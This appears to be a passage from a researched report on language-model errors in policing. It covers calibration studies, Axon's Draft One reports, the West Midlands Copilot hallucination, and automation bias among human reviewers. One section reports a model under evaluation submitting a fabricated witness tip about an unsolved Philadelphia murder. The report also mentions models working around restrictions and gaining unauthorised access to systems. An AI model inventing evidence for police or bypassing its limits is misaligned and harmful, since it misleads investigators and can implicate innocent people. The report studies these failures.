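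*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models stated 88 per cent confidence on average and were right 79 per cent of the time. The models were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. In one test, they were given a person's sex and current age, guessed the age at which the person would die, and stated how likely the guess was to be within a certain number of years. The researchers knew the true probabilities from official life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, the models stated a probability of 34.2 per cent on average, but the true figure was 9.6 per cent.

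People show the same pattern, and one explanation is that as a task gets harder, confidence falls more slowly than accuracy. Identifying an offender from thin evidence would be one of the harder tasks. However, the models in this study are now old, and the five that reasoned before answering were already much better calibrated on the life-table test, with an average stated confidence of 53.5 per cent and an accuracy of 54.2 per cent.

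A score can be wrong as a probability and still be useful for ranking. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked a more recent model, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, to choose open mathematical conjectures that, by its own estimate, it had at least an even chance of settling, and to forecast its success on each. It then attempted 87 of them. When a randomly chosen conjecture it settled is compared with a randomly chosen one it did not, the settled one has a 71 per cent chance of having the higher forecast, compared with 50 per cent for guesswork. Ranking leads this accurately would help officers decide which to check first, but it would leave many wrong names near the top.

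Web search may make a model more confident in its wrong answers. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared a small model with and without search on the same general-knowledge questions. Search raised accuracy from 15.5 to 43.1 per cent in a version trained to use it. But on questions that the model got wrong in every version, its average confidence rose from 88 to 95 per cent. Running code had the opposite effect on mathematics problems, probably because code gives a definite result, while search returns pages that look relevant whether or not they answer the question. The researchers considerably reduced the overconfidence by rewarding models in training for correct answers and penalising them for confidence in wrong ones.

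*BrowseConf* (2025) reports a more favourable result for web agents. On difficult search tasks, an agent's high-confidence answers were right much more often than its low-confidence ones. The two results are compatible, because an agent can be too confident overall and still be more confident when it is right.

Some confidence scores are too similar to rank answers by. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), open models small enough for a police force to run on its own computers state near-maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether they are right or wrong. *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar* reports a similar problem with the probability of a "yes" read directly from the model. In large files, 83 per cent of one model's wrong answers had a probability of at least 0.9999. No threshold on that scale could separate them from the right answers,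 although the model's unrounded internal scores did differ. An investigator who saw "99.99 per cent" on the screen would have no reason to suspect the problem.

Confidence scores can also be too low. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* found that one language-model matching tool, fuzzylink, was more accurate than its scores suggested when names were in different scripts, and that an older statistical method was well calibrated on voter records. A small labelled sample is enough to rescale the scores. Rescaling doesn't change the matches, but it gives reviewers a better estimate of how likely each match is to be correct.

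### Why repeated answers can repeat an error

Another common check is to ask the same question several times. An uncertain model will often give different answers, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Adam Kalai's birthday. Disagreement between runs is therefore a good warning sign, though agreement is much weaker evidence that the answer is right.

Each run draws from the same probabilities. If a wrong answer has a 99 per cent chance, 15 runs will all return it about 86 per cent of the time. Repetition shows how likely the model is to give an answer, and a false answer can be very likely, for example because many texts contain the same misconception. An error in the input can also make a false answer likely. If Daniel Reed's file contains another man's conviction, every run uses the same wrong record.

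Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked for errors that a model repeated in all of 15 extra samples. Larger models made fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. The researchers then tested a method that flags an answer as doubtful when the samples differ in meaning. For errors that varied, the method had an 82 to 92 per cent chance of ranking a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one. For repeated errors, the chance was 36 to 54 per cent, no better than guessing and often worse. It can be worse because right answers vary a little between samples, so the method can rank them as more doubtful than errors that never vary.

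Taking a majority vote over a model's repeated answers may improve record matching only a little. In Shrestha (2026), *When Do LLMs Actually Help With Data Quality?*, GPT-4o-mini judged 200 pairs of product listings five times each. It gave the same answer all five times for 198 pairs, so a majority vote had almost nothing to correct. Voting raised F1 from 96.9 to 97.4 per cent, at five times the cost. The products were fairly easy to match, and police notes might produce more variation.

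A different model is a better check than asking the same model again. Qwen2.5-14B kept repeating an error on some questions, and Llama 3.1-70B, a model from another developer, repeated the same error on only 9.6 per cent of them. Tan and colleagues also improved error detection by combining signals from inside two models, though this requires access that the makers of closed models don't usually give. The questions were about trivia and science, and the errors probably came from the models' own knowledge. Two models that read the same misleading records can still make the same mistake, as they did with the two researchers named Kim.

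### What an abstention means

A model may also decline to name anyone, which deserves at least as much attention as a name. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 test showing that training models to reason can make them worse at abstaining and lead to confident hallucinations. In their own test, however, giving GPT-5 more time to reason mostly improved its calibration. The first finding is about how a developer trains a model, while the second is about how long a trained model works on a question.

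A model may abstain for reasons other than doubt. In *ConfidenceBench*, most refusals came from questions about the wording of books, and most of those refusals were due to copyright. A model asked to identify a suspect may similarly refuse for privacy reasons, however strong the evidence. It helps to ask the model why it abstained, and to offer "no one" and "I can't help with that" as separate answers.

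Suppose a model answers "no one" in three runs and "Daniel Reed" in two. The three abstentions are a warning that the evidence against Reed is thin, but they do not clear him or show that the offender is missing from the records. In the Hacker News test, the agent abstained on 86 users, although all of them had a LinkedIn page.

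## Invented details in police reports, intelligence and tips

A model that drafts a police report can leave a gap for the officer to fill rather than guess. If it does guess, the guess enters the case as an ordinary sentence with no confidence score.

### From body camera to signature

Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to American police, sells Draft One, a program that drafts police reports from recordings of incidents. According to Criminal Legal News, an early version used only the audio. One AI process transcribed the speech, and another, based on OpenAI's GPT-4, wrote a first-person narrative from the transcript and prompted the officer for more information.

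A hypothetical burglary call illustrates where errors can enter. The victim, her neighbour Daniel Reed and Reed's brother are in her hallway with an officer. She says, "I thought it was Daniel, but it wasn't him." The brother says he heard glass break at about nine and went round the back to look.

Errors can begin at transcription, the first step. If the brother talks over the end of the victim's sentence, the transcript may contain only "I thought it was Daniel". The American Civil Liberties Union warned in a paper on automated police reports that speech recognition can also produce words nobody spoke (ACLU (2024)). The drafting model may then add its own errors. Some tools use an LLM to correct the transcript's wording, but Calder and colleagues report that this can create new errors if developers have not trained the model for the task. They also warn that the filters that keep chatbots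 polite may remove a swear word from a transcript, although the exact words can be essential to proving an offence.

The software also has to label each passage with a speaker. If it attributes the brother's words to Daniel Reed, Reed appears to have placed himself behind the house at the time of the burglary, even though every word in the transcript is correct.

The drafting model then rewrites what people said as an account of what happened. It might write that Reed "was at the rear of the property at approximately 9 p.m." and leave out the breaking glass that was the reason for going there. The transcript also lacks anything the microphone missed. If the officer asks the victim whether she has seen a certain man before and she shakes her head, the transcript contains a question with no answer. A wrong guess by the model can be very small. Calder and colleagues give the example of a model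 that chooses "he" or "she" based on a person's job, which someone reviewing the statement might not notice.

Next, the officer edits the draft. He is the best person to correct it because he was there, but he may be editing hours later, after several other calls. He can also add errors when he fills gaps from memory. Once he signs, the narrative is his account, and a prosecutor who reads "Reed stated" will assume that the officer heard Reed say it.

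### Axon's safeguards and its blind study

Axon has published a sample draft about a traffic stop, with bracketed gaps where the officer should insert how he measured the driver's speed and why he gave a warning instead of a citation. This safeguard makes missing facts easy to see, but it only helps when the model leaves a gap instead of writing a plausible sentence.

Axon also limits the model's freedom with what it calls a "creativity dial", according to Popular Science's *Cops are using AI software to write police reports*. This is presumably the setting that engineers call temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. If a word has probability p at a temperature of 1, then at temperature T:

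new probability = p^(1/T) ÷ (sum of p^(1/T) over all candidate words)

Suppose the model's probabilities for who went behind the house are 70 per cent for Daniel and 30 per cent for his brother. At a temperature of 0.5, they become 84 and 16 per cent, and at a temperature close to zero the model names Daniel every time. A low temperature should reduce fanciful additions, but it makes an error more likely when the most likely word is wrong.

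Officers are the last safeguard, and Axon tells them to review drafts closely. Some departments add their own limits. In 2024, the Oklahoma City police used Draft One only for minor incidents without arrests, while a department in Indiana allowed it for any kind of case.

Axon compared the quality of finished reports written with and without Draft One (*Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives*). Officers wrote half of the 118 reports unaided and produced the other half by editing Draft One's drafts. Twenty-four outside experts in law enforcement, criminal law, and equity and inclusion rated the reports from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent) without knowing which were which.

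| Quality | Officer alone | Draft One, edited by officer |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 3.73 | 3.83 |
| Neutrality | 4.12 | 4.13 |
| Objectivity | 4.11 | 4.12 |
| Terminology | 3.97 | 4.20 |
| Coherence | 3.75 | 4.05 |

Axon considers the differences in terminology and coherence statistically significant, with p-values of 0.033 and 0.019. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two kinds of report were equally good. These results are fairly weak evidence because the study made five comparisons, and each could look significant by chance. A common correction for this would require a p-value below 0.01, and neither result is that low. Still, nothing in the ratings suggests that Draft One made the finished reports worse.

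None of the five ratings measures whether a report is true. Axon does not describe comparing the reports with the footage, and an expert who has only the text cannot tell a real detail from an invented one. An invented description might raise the completeness score, because the scoring guide required experts to mark reports down for missing descriptions. Axon credits the results partly to calibration that it says "ensures that the generated narratives remain factual and reliable", but the study did not test that claim.

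The study also counted vigorous words about suspects, such as "run" rather than "walk". Reports written with Draft One had fewer of them, which Axon suggests supports the presumption of innocence. It may, but writing "walked" when the suspect ran is also an error, even though it favours the suspect.

### Errors that came to light

In the best-known error, AI software wrote in a Heber City, Utah, police report that an officer had turned into a frog. His body camera had picked up the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background, and the software included part of the film's story (Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026)). A local television station identified the software as Draft One. The department noticed the error, kept using AI and added more review.

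The error about the frog would not have led to an arrest. But if the television had been showing a crime drama, the same fault could have attributed an actor's threat to a suspect, and the officer would have had less reason to question the sentence. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) makes a similar point about a single preposition. A suspect who reached "toward" his waistband made an ambiguous movement, but one who reached "into" it may have been going for a gun. A tool that uses only audio has no images to show which movement he made.

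Prosecutors in King County, Washington, came across a more believable mistake. In a 2024 memo they described a report, written with AI, that placed an officer at a scene he had not attended. The report had reached the prosecutors, so the officer who submitted it had presumably missed the error. An extra officer doesn't accuse anybody, but he would look like an additional witness to whatever the report alleges. (In November 2026 prosecutors in Maricopa County, Arizona, emailed police agencies about disclosing AI use in written narratives, according to Grigg (2026), in *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*.)

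In an October 2026 test in Australia, an AI-drafted report recorded a threat that a woman had denied, an error that could have implicated someone directly. A denial usually contains most of the words of the accusation, so a model that misses the "no" can turn it into evidence of a crime. Australian police may soon use such tools routinely. Agencies there have spent $400 million on Axon's Tasers, cameras and cloud storage, and Sainsbury (2026), in *AI and the police. Axon's phantom officers and a vanishing audit trail*, expects report-writing AI to follow.

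Form One, a newer Axon product that fills in forms, made more routine errors. Police in Lafayette tested it for seven months. In emails that Forbes obtained, officers complained that it had trouble recording the right names and number plates even when they were stated clearly in the footage (Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026)). One officer wrote that a form he used to complete by hand in 30 seconds now took three minutes because of the corrections.

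These mundane errors are probably the most likely to lead to the wrong person. A number plate with one wrong character may belong to another real car, and a search will return that owner's name and address. The Lafayette officers caught the errors they complained about because they knew the correct plate, but their emails cannot show how many other errors they missed.

### The description no witness gave

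In the Hertfordshire trial, ADA's invented description of a woman with average height and brown hair appeared in a draft MG11, the standard form for witness statements in England. The description added to the witness's evidence, whereas errors in section headings and punctuation can leave that evidence unchanged.

An invented description matters because police and courts use descriptions to decide whether they have the right person. In England and Wales, officers must record a witness's first description of a suspect before holding an identification procedure. The defence can compare it with the suspect's appearance, and a poor fit is a reason to doubt the identification. If software invented the description, this comparison doesn't test what the witness saw.

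The arithmetic from the section on base rates shows how much a vague description can add to the suspicion against someone. Suppose that an offender is one of 20 women, and that one in four of the innocent women has average height and brown hair. Without the description, each of the 20 has a 5 per cent chance of being the offender. If a witness really gave the description and it was accurate, the chance for a woman who fits it rises to about 17 per cent. If the description was invented, her chance should stay at 5 per cent, but an investigator who trusts the statement will still raise it to about 17 per cent. The investigator may also rule out the real offender if she is tall and blonde.

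Such a sentence is hard to catch because it is so ordinary. Calder and colleagues point out that finding an addition depends partly on what the people in the interview remember. The witness may remember that she never described the woman. But if the woman did have brown hair, the witness may sign the statement because the description is true. If she isn't sure, reading the description could influence what she later remembers.

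Using the same tool for several statements creates another risk. Calder and colleagues warn that officers' accounts of an incident, often formulaic already, could become nearly identical after an LLM has processed them. A defence lawyer could then suggest collusion. But if a tool invented the same typical description of the woman in two witnesses' statements, the witnesses would seem to corroborate each other, although neither had mentioned her appearance.

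### The football match that never took place

West Midlands Police used an AI-generated falsehood in an assessment of a whole group, the supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv. On 16 October 2025 a safety advisory group in Birmingham, which advises the city council on public events, decided that the supporters should not attend a match at Aston Villa. The police had recommended the ban, largely because of disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024.

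After public criticism, the group's chair asked the police to set out their evidence in writing for another meeting on 24 October. The resulting report listed a match against West Ham United on 9 November 2023 as Maccabi Tel Aviv's most recent in the United Kingdom and named the competition, but the match never took place. An interviewee from the force told inspectors that the error came from a search with Microsoft Copilot and was "an AI hallucination" (Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*).

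The force took six weeks to give Parliament the right explanation. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs on 1 December that the match came from "social media scraping", and on 6 January that the force did not use AI and had found the match through Google. He corrected this in a letter on 12 January and apologised. The Home Affairs Committee's inquiry report, *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), concludes that he did not intentionally mislead MPs. The committee saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that officers had not initially told him about it, so the false detail reached the force's formal advice without him knowing where it came from.

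The claim about the West Ham match contained no accusation, but other claims in the written report were more damaging. The inspectors compared those claims with statements from Dutch police and with official reports.

| Claim about Amsterdam | Evidence the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| 5,000 officers deployed | Dutch commanders said 1,200 |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group |
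| Fans committed serious assaults on Muslim taxi drivers | One report of an assault on one driver |
| Several Dutch officers injured | One officer suffered hearing loss |

The committee found that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also originated in a Copilot query, but it did not attribute each claim to a source. People were responsible for some of the errors. Guildford, for example, called the figure of 5,000 officers a "professional assumption". The claim about the river swaps the victim and the attackers. Copilot made a similar mistake when it accused the court reporter Martin Bernklau of other people's crimes, but a tired officer reading a translated report could also make it.

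Copilot's invented match cannot have caused the original decision to impose the ban, because it appeared in a report written afterwards. However, a senior officer's letter of 10 October already included questionable claims, some from an AI search. Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, found that the police did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies when they briefed the group on 16 October, though he thought the commanders would have had them in mind. There were also real reasons for concern, including intelligence that some local people were being urged to "arm themselves".

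Cooke and the committee both blamed confirmation bias: the police gave too much weight to information that supported what they already thought about the fans. This seems the best explanation. Copilot supplied some false information that fit those views, and the force did not check it, though checking the football match would have taken a minute. Some of the material in the written report had bypassed the force's intelligence unit, and the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report. Some of the report's other claims began to be publicly discredited only after The Sunday Times asked Dutch police about it.

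The report attributed violence to 500 or 600 fans. No individual fan became a suspect, but supporters who had done nothing could not attend the match. West Midlands Police has since barred AI from similar intelligence work, and in September 2026 Guildford and three other officers and staff were still under investigation for possible gross misconduct (Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026)).

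### The Philadelphia murder tip

Unlike the cases above, the false tip about a Philadelphia homicide did not depend on a person choosing to put the model's words into a police document.

The false tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic was testing by having it invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The instructions did not rule out submitting forms, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, the model told the police it recalled "someone matching the description" near the scene, and asked them to get in touch if this was relevant.

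The web page did not describe the perpetrator (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026)), so there was nothing for the person to match. The model copied the tip's only specific detail, a street name, from that page. Because the detail came from the police, finding the same street in the case file would not have corroborated the tip. A detective who checked and found the street correct might still have trusted the tip more.

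Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended behaviour the company had found. Anthropic describes the real-world impact of the cases as minimal and considers them much less severe than earlier incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the company also said most of the behaviours were forms of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task. That explanation does not seem to fit the tip very well, since nothing prevented the model from submitting the form. More likely, the model treated the form as an exercise and wrote a witness account because that would be a convincing answer to a request for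 witnesses.

The tip did no known harm because the spam filter stopped it, which was partly luck. Officials did not explain why the filter caught it, so outsiders cannot judge whether the filter would catch a similar message with more detail. The police learned of the tip from Anthropic on 7 October and called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can reliably catch such behaviour.

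Police have always received false tips from people, and detectives know that an anonymous message may be worthless. A false tip from a model is harder to investigate in one respect, because there is no recording to check it against, as there is for a drafted report, and no human witness to question.

### Why a list of incidents is not an error rate

No public figure exists for the share of AI-drafted police reports that contain a false statement about a person. Axon's study measured the quality of the writing. The evaluation of ADA in Hertfordshire compared statements written by officers with statements written by the tool, but the two sets came from different interviews, so the comparison could not show which were more faithful to what witnesses said. The Lafayette emails contain complaints but no count of all the forms.

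Police forces often cannot work out an error rate from their own files either. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, found in 2025 that Draft One kept no record of which parts of a report the AI wrote and which the officer added. Without that record, nobody can count how many errors officers corrected, or tell whether a remaining error came from the model or the officer. Some jurisdictions now have laws on disclosing AI use and keeping drafts, which the safeguards section covers.

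The known incidents cannot fill this gap. A rate requires the number of reports checked as well as the number of errors, and incidents also become public for reasons that have little to do with how common they are. Suppose officers use a tool for 10,000 reports, of which 10 contain an absurd error and 100 a plausible one. If officers and supervisors catch 9 of the absurd errors and 20 of the plausible ones, people will know of 29 errors, and almost a third of these will be absurd. Another 81 will remain in signed reports, and 80 of them will be plausible. Anyone who judged the tool by the known errors would underestimate how many there were and misjudge what kind they were. (A blind study of 92 supervisors, discussed in the next section, bears on how well people spot them.)

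In a useful test, people would list the facts in each of a random sample of recordings without seeing the AI draft. Researchers could then compare each list with the raw draft, the version the officer signed, and a report that another officer at the same incident wrote without AI. The last comparison matters because officers also forget things and mix people up, and a tool with a known error rate could still be more accurate than a tired officer's memory. Comparing the raw draft with the signed version would show how many errors the officer removed and how many they added.

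The sample would have to be large, because errors that implicate someone may be rare. If researchers check n reports and find no such error, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If Axon had checked its 59 Draft One reports against the footage and found no errors, up to about 5 per cent of such reports could still contain a serious error. To show that the rate was below one in 1,000, researchers would need to check about 3,000 reports and find no such errors.

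## What human review catches and what it misses

Axon relies on officers to correct its drafts, and the Home Office on trained staff to reject incorrect face matches. A reviewer can notice that a statement is false only if it conflicts with something she can read, watch, remember or look up, and most reviewers have only some of these sources.

### What it takes to see an error

The table sorts errors by the least a reviewer would need in order to see them.

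| What the reviewer needs | Example of an error | Who could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The text alone | A report puts Daniel Reed at the burglary at 9 p.m. and in a police cell from 8 p.m. | Anyone who reads the report |
| The original recording or record | A report mentions earlier threats, but on the footage the woman denies there were any | Anyone who opens the footage |
| Personal memory | A report has a witness pointing at Reed, when she pointed at the man beside him, out of the camera's view | The people who were there |
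| Evidence outside the file | Reed's file contains another man's conviction and no date of birth | Anyone who requests the court record, or Reed himself |

The false threat comes from the Australian test of Draft One. According to *AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026), the case involved someone with a hidden firearm. A sentence about earlier threats fitted that story, so a reader with only the text would have had no reason to doubt it. The police caught the error because they were trying the tool on a past case and compared its draft with the footage.

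Some errors get harder to catch with time. On the night of the burglary, the officer remembers which man the witness pointed at, so he can catch a misidentification. If he has forgotten by the trial, nobody can catch it unless the witness remembers.

### Ninety-two supervisors and eighty reports

In many police departments, a sergeant has to approve a report before it goes any further. Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina and a former police officer, tested how well experienced supervisors judge AI-assisted reports. He and his colleagues recruited 92 supervisors, all sergeants or above, who had been responsible for approving reports for an average of 21.8 years. They made 354 evaluations of 80 reports from an earlier randomised trial. Officers had written 20 of the reports with the AI tool Draft One, according to the ACLU, and the supervisors did not know which.

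They could not tell, and their guesses were no better than coin flips.

Yet the supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy (p = 0.038). Adams estimates that using AI moves a typical report from about the 50th to the 36th percentile of perceived accuracy among conventional reports. If the ratings follow a bell curve, that is a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations, which is noticeable but not large.

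These percentiles measure the supervisors' impressions of the reports, not the number of errors in them. The supervisors may have noticed signs of error, such as a confused sequence of events. They may also have disliked the style, since the AI-assisted reports used longer words and were harder to read. Adams and his colleagues found that the ratings did not follow two objective measures of complexity, which counts against that explanation, but other features of the writing could still have affected the ratings. A clear, orderly report could also score very well even if it attributed another man's conviction to Daniel Reed.

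The statistical evidence is also fairly weak. The researchers tested several ratings, and this result, like Axon's, would not be statistically significant after the usual correction for multiple tests. They point out that all six of their estimates were unfavourable to AI. If the estimates were independent, all six would point in the same direction, for or against AI, about 3 per cent of the time by chance. But the same people rated the same reports on every measure, so a general dislike of a few reports could have lowered several ratings at once. The study found no reliable difference in overall quality between the two kinds of report.

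The approvals are more worrying than the ratings. Supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports as less complete, which makes sense for a tool that works only from a transcript, but they approved about 22 per cent of reports whether or not officers had used AI. The ACLU takes the ratings as a sign that experienced managers are not fooled by AI's polish. That may be true, but a supervisor's doubts do not help a suspect if the supervisor still approves the report.

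An approval rate of 22 per cent means that supervisors return most reports of both kinds, and it matches earlier estimates for first drafts in the field. The officer then looks at the returned report again. Whether this removes false statements about people depends on what the supervisor asks for. Adding a phone number or fixing the grammar would not remove them.

### The officer's memory

The officer who attended the incident can catch errors that no supervisor could, as long as he remembers what happened. In *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), a podcast from the research institute RTI International, Adams argues that officers will probably remember less about an incident if they review a report instead of writing it, because writing is a way of thinking the events through. He suggests asking a sergeant whether, after a year, she would remember a report she wrote or one she read.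 Fradella and White report that officers in a pilot in Warren, Michigan, had to write as little as 10 per cent of a narrative themselves.

Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief, adds in the same podcast that people check a new tool's output closely at first and then become complacent. If so, a pilot lasting a few weeks will overestimate how many errors officers catch in the long run.

Officers' own impressions are a poor guide here. Adams's earlier trial of Draft One, with 85 officers and 755 reports, found that it saved no time, whereas Axon had advertised a saving of 82 per cent. About half of the officers nevertheless believed it had saved them time. Officers who say they check every draft carefully could be mistaken in the same way. (A kinder explanation for the missing savings is that officers did spend the time on checking.)

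A false draft can also change what its reader remembers, which could make the errors harder for an officer to catch. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident. A day later, the participants read an AI-generated report that was either accurate or contained false details, and then took memory tests. The false details significantly impaired their memory of the incident and influenced how they saw it, especially if they identified strongly with the police.

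Looking for errors in the report and watching the body camera footage both reduced the damage. The published abstract calls these precautions "largely effective", but the researchers' 2026 conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*, calls the protection partial. Older work supports the more cautious description. In *Believing is Seeing* (2017), Jones, Crozier and Strange showed people body camera footage, an officer's misleading report, or both. The report misled people even when the footage did not support it, according to Discover magazine.

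Watching the footage can also lead people to delete true details. When researchers let participants amend their statements after viewing body-worn video, the participants corrected errors but also deleted things they had experienced that the camera had not recorded. An officer who amends a report this way might delete the one observation that contradicts the draft, such as which man the witness pointed at.

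### How often people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and look less hard for evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when an officer signs a draft that credits Reed with his brother's words. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when an officer fails to notice that the draft left out the breaking glass.

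In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people, over five experiments, about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their LLM nearly always got wrong, so anyone who followed its advice would almost certainly be wrong too.

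The table shows the results of one of the experiments, in which some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

| | Without AI | With AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer, no money at stake | 17% | 1% |
| Declined to answer, money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| Correct, no money at stake | 28% | 10% |
| Correct, money at stake | 33% | 17% |
| Average confidence, no money at stake | 29.6 | 75.9 |
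| Average confidence, money at stake | 37.7 | 73.5 |

Participants with access to AI were right about a third to a half as often as those without it, and about twice as confident. Offering them money slightly reduced how often they asked for advice, from 5.44 to 4.93 times in six questions, and helped them get more answers right. But AI access had made them less willing to say "I don't know", and the money did little to change that. In a later experiment, the researchers reminded people of the money before every question, and participants declined to answer 8 per cent of the time with AI, compared with 41 per cent without it. Displaying the advice automatically, as a search engine does, had much the same effect as letting people ask for it.

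In an investigation, "I don't know who did this" is often the correct conclusion, so people's failure to give that answer matters more there than in a trivia test. But the participants had no way to check a film, nobody's liberty depended on their answers, and the questions were designed to produce errors. An LLM is normally right far more often, which makes following it sensible. The researchers found that newer models answered most of the questions correctly, although all of them failed on the hardest one.

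Professionals follow wrong advice too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. Police may come to trust a tool in the same way after it has been right for months.

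The effect was much smaller in a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). Experts estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour, then saw an AI estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across an important cut-off to the AI's side. This corrected an error in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38, which is about 7 per cent of all assessments. Committing to an answer first may have protected them, since *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. The 7 per cent understates the risk from a wrong suggestion, because the 560 assessments include those where the AI was right.

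Time pressure did not make the pathologists give in more often, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger. Police reviewers will often be short of time. In *Your officers are already using AI for reports*, Dowd (2026), a retired police chief, describes an officer facing a blank screen at two in the morning with the arrest already made. The officer is probably least able to check a draft at that hour, which is also when a draft is most welcome.

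Who reviews the output also matters. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people from West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on an identification task. When the AI gave wrong advice on easy cases, the West Point group's odds of following it were about 61 per cent lower (logistic regression coefficient −0.937). If 30 per cent of the public had followed the advice, for example, about 14 per cent of a comparable West Point group would have.

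In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check suggested figures for carbon emissions against tables in company reports. Unlike the people who answered the film questions, these participants could see the right answer, but they still corrected fewer errors when a correction required extra work. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, and bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. If officers have to fill in a form to reject a match but can accept it with one click, a police force should expect them to accept too many matches.

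These results may apply less to experienced officers doing their normal job. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work, and the studies that did the same but still reported bias found much weaker effects. Many of the other studies used paid online workers, who had little reason to be careful.

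A randomised trial in real clinics also points to a smaller effect. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors who had help from the chatbot with notes by doctors who did not. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, so the doctors had evidently not copied the chatbot's text. Unlike a supervisor with a finished report, they also had the patient in the room and could ask their own questions. The comparison does not show how they would have handled a false answer from the chatbot.

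Experienced officers who can check the facts will probably resist wrong advice much better than the people given the film questions, but not reliably. Direct evidence is still scarce. *AI-assisted risk assessment in investigative contexts* (Akue, 2026) describes an experiment on AI-assisted counter-terrorism analysis, using realistic cases, that was due to finish in September.

The bias that leads people to accept wrong suggestions also leads them to accept correct ones. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made a right decision about ten times as likely, while wrong advice made the professionals less accurate than they were alone. Training officers to distrust every suggestion would therefore lose good leads, so they need to be able to tell good suggestions from bad ones.

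### When an explanation persuades

Older matching software gave a reviewer a score, whereas an LLM can write a paragraph arguing that the bicycle account belongs to Daniel Reed. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that such fluent explanations make advice seem more credible. The added effect of fluency is hard to quantify, and *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it a plausible concern that the studies it reviewed did not test directly.

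The evidence on explanations in general is mixed. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, but *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* notes that an explanation can help a doctor check the reasoning behind a diagnosis. *Trusting the Tool* offers a way to reconcile the two: explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone.

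Suppose the model writes that Reed's writing style and circumstances are "strongly consistent" with the seller's account. An officer could not check this without reading everything Reed and the seller had posted, so she will probably accept or reject it on instinct. If the model instead writes that Reed and the seller both mentioned a broken wrist on 3 March, and links to the two posts, she can check the claim in a minute.

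This check can confirm that both posts are genuine, but they may still be about two different people's wrists. The officer then knows that the explanation is accurate, but not that it singles out Reed. For that, she would need to know how many other people in the pool fit it as well. An explanation made entirely of true statements can therefore be more misleading than one with an obvious mistake, because every statement the officer checks turns out to be true.

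### The grandmother in Tennessee

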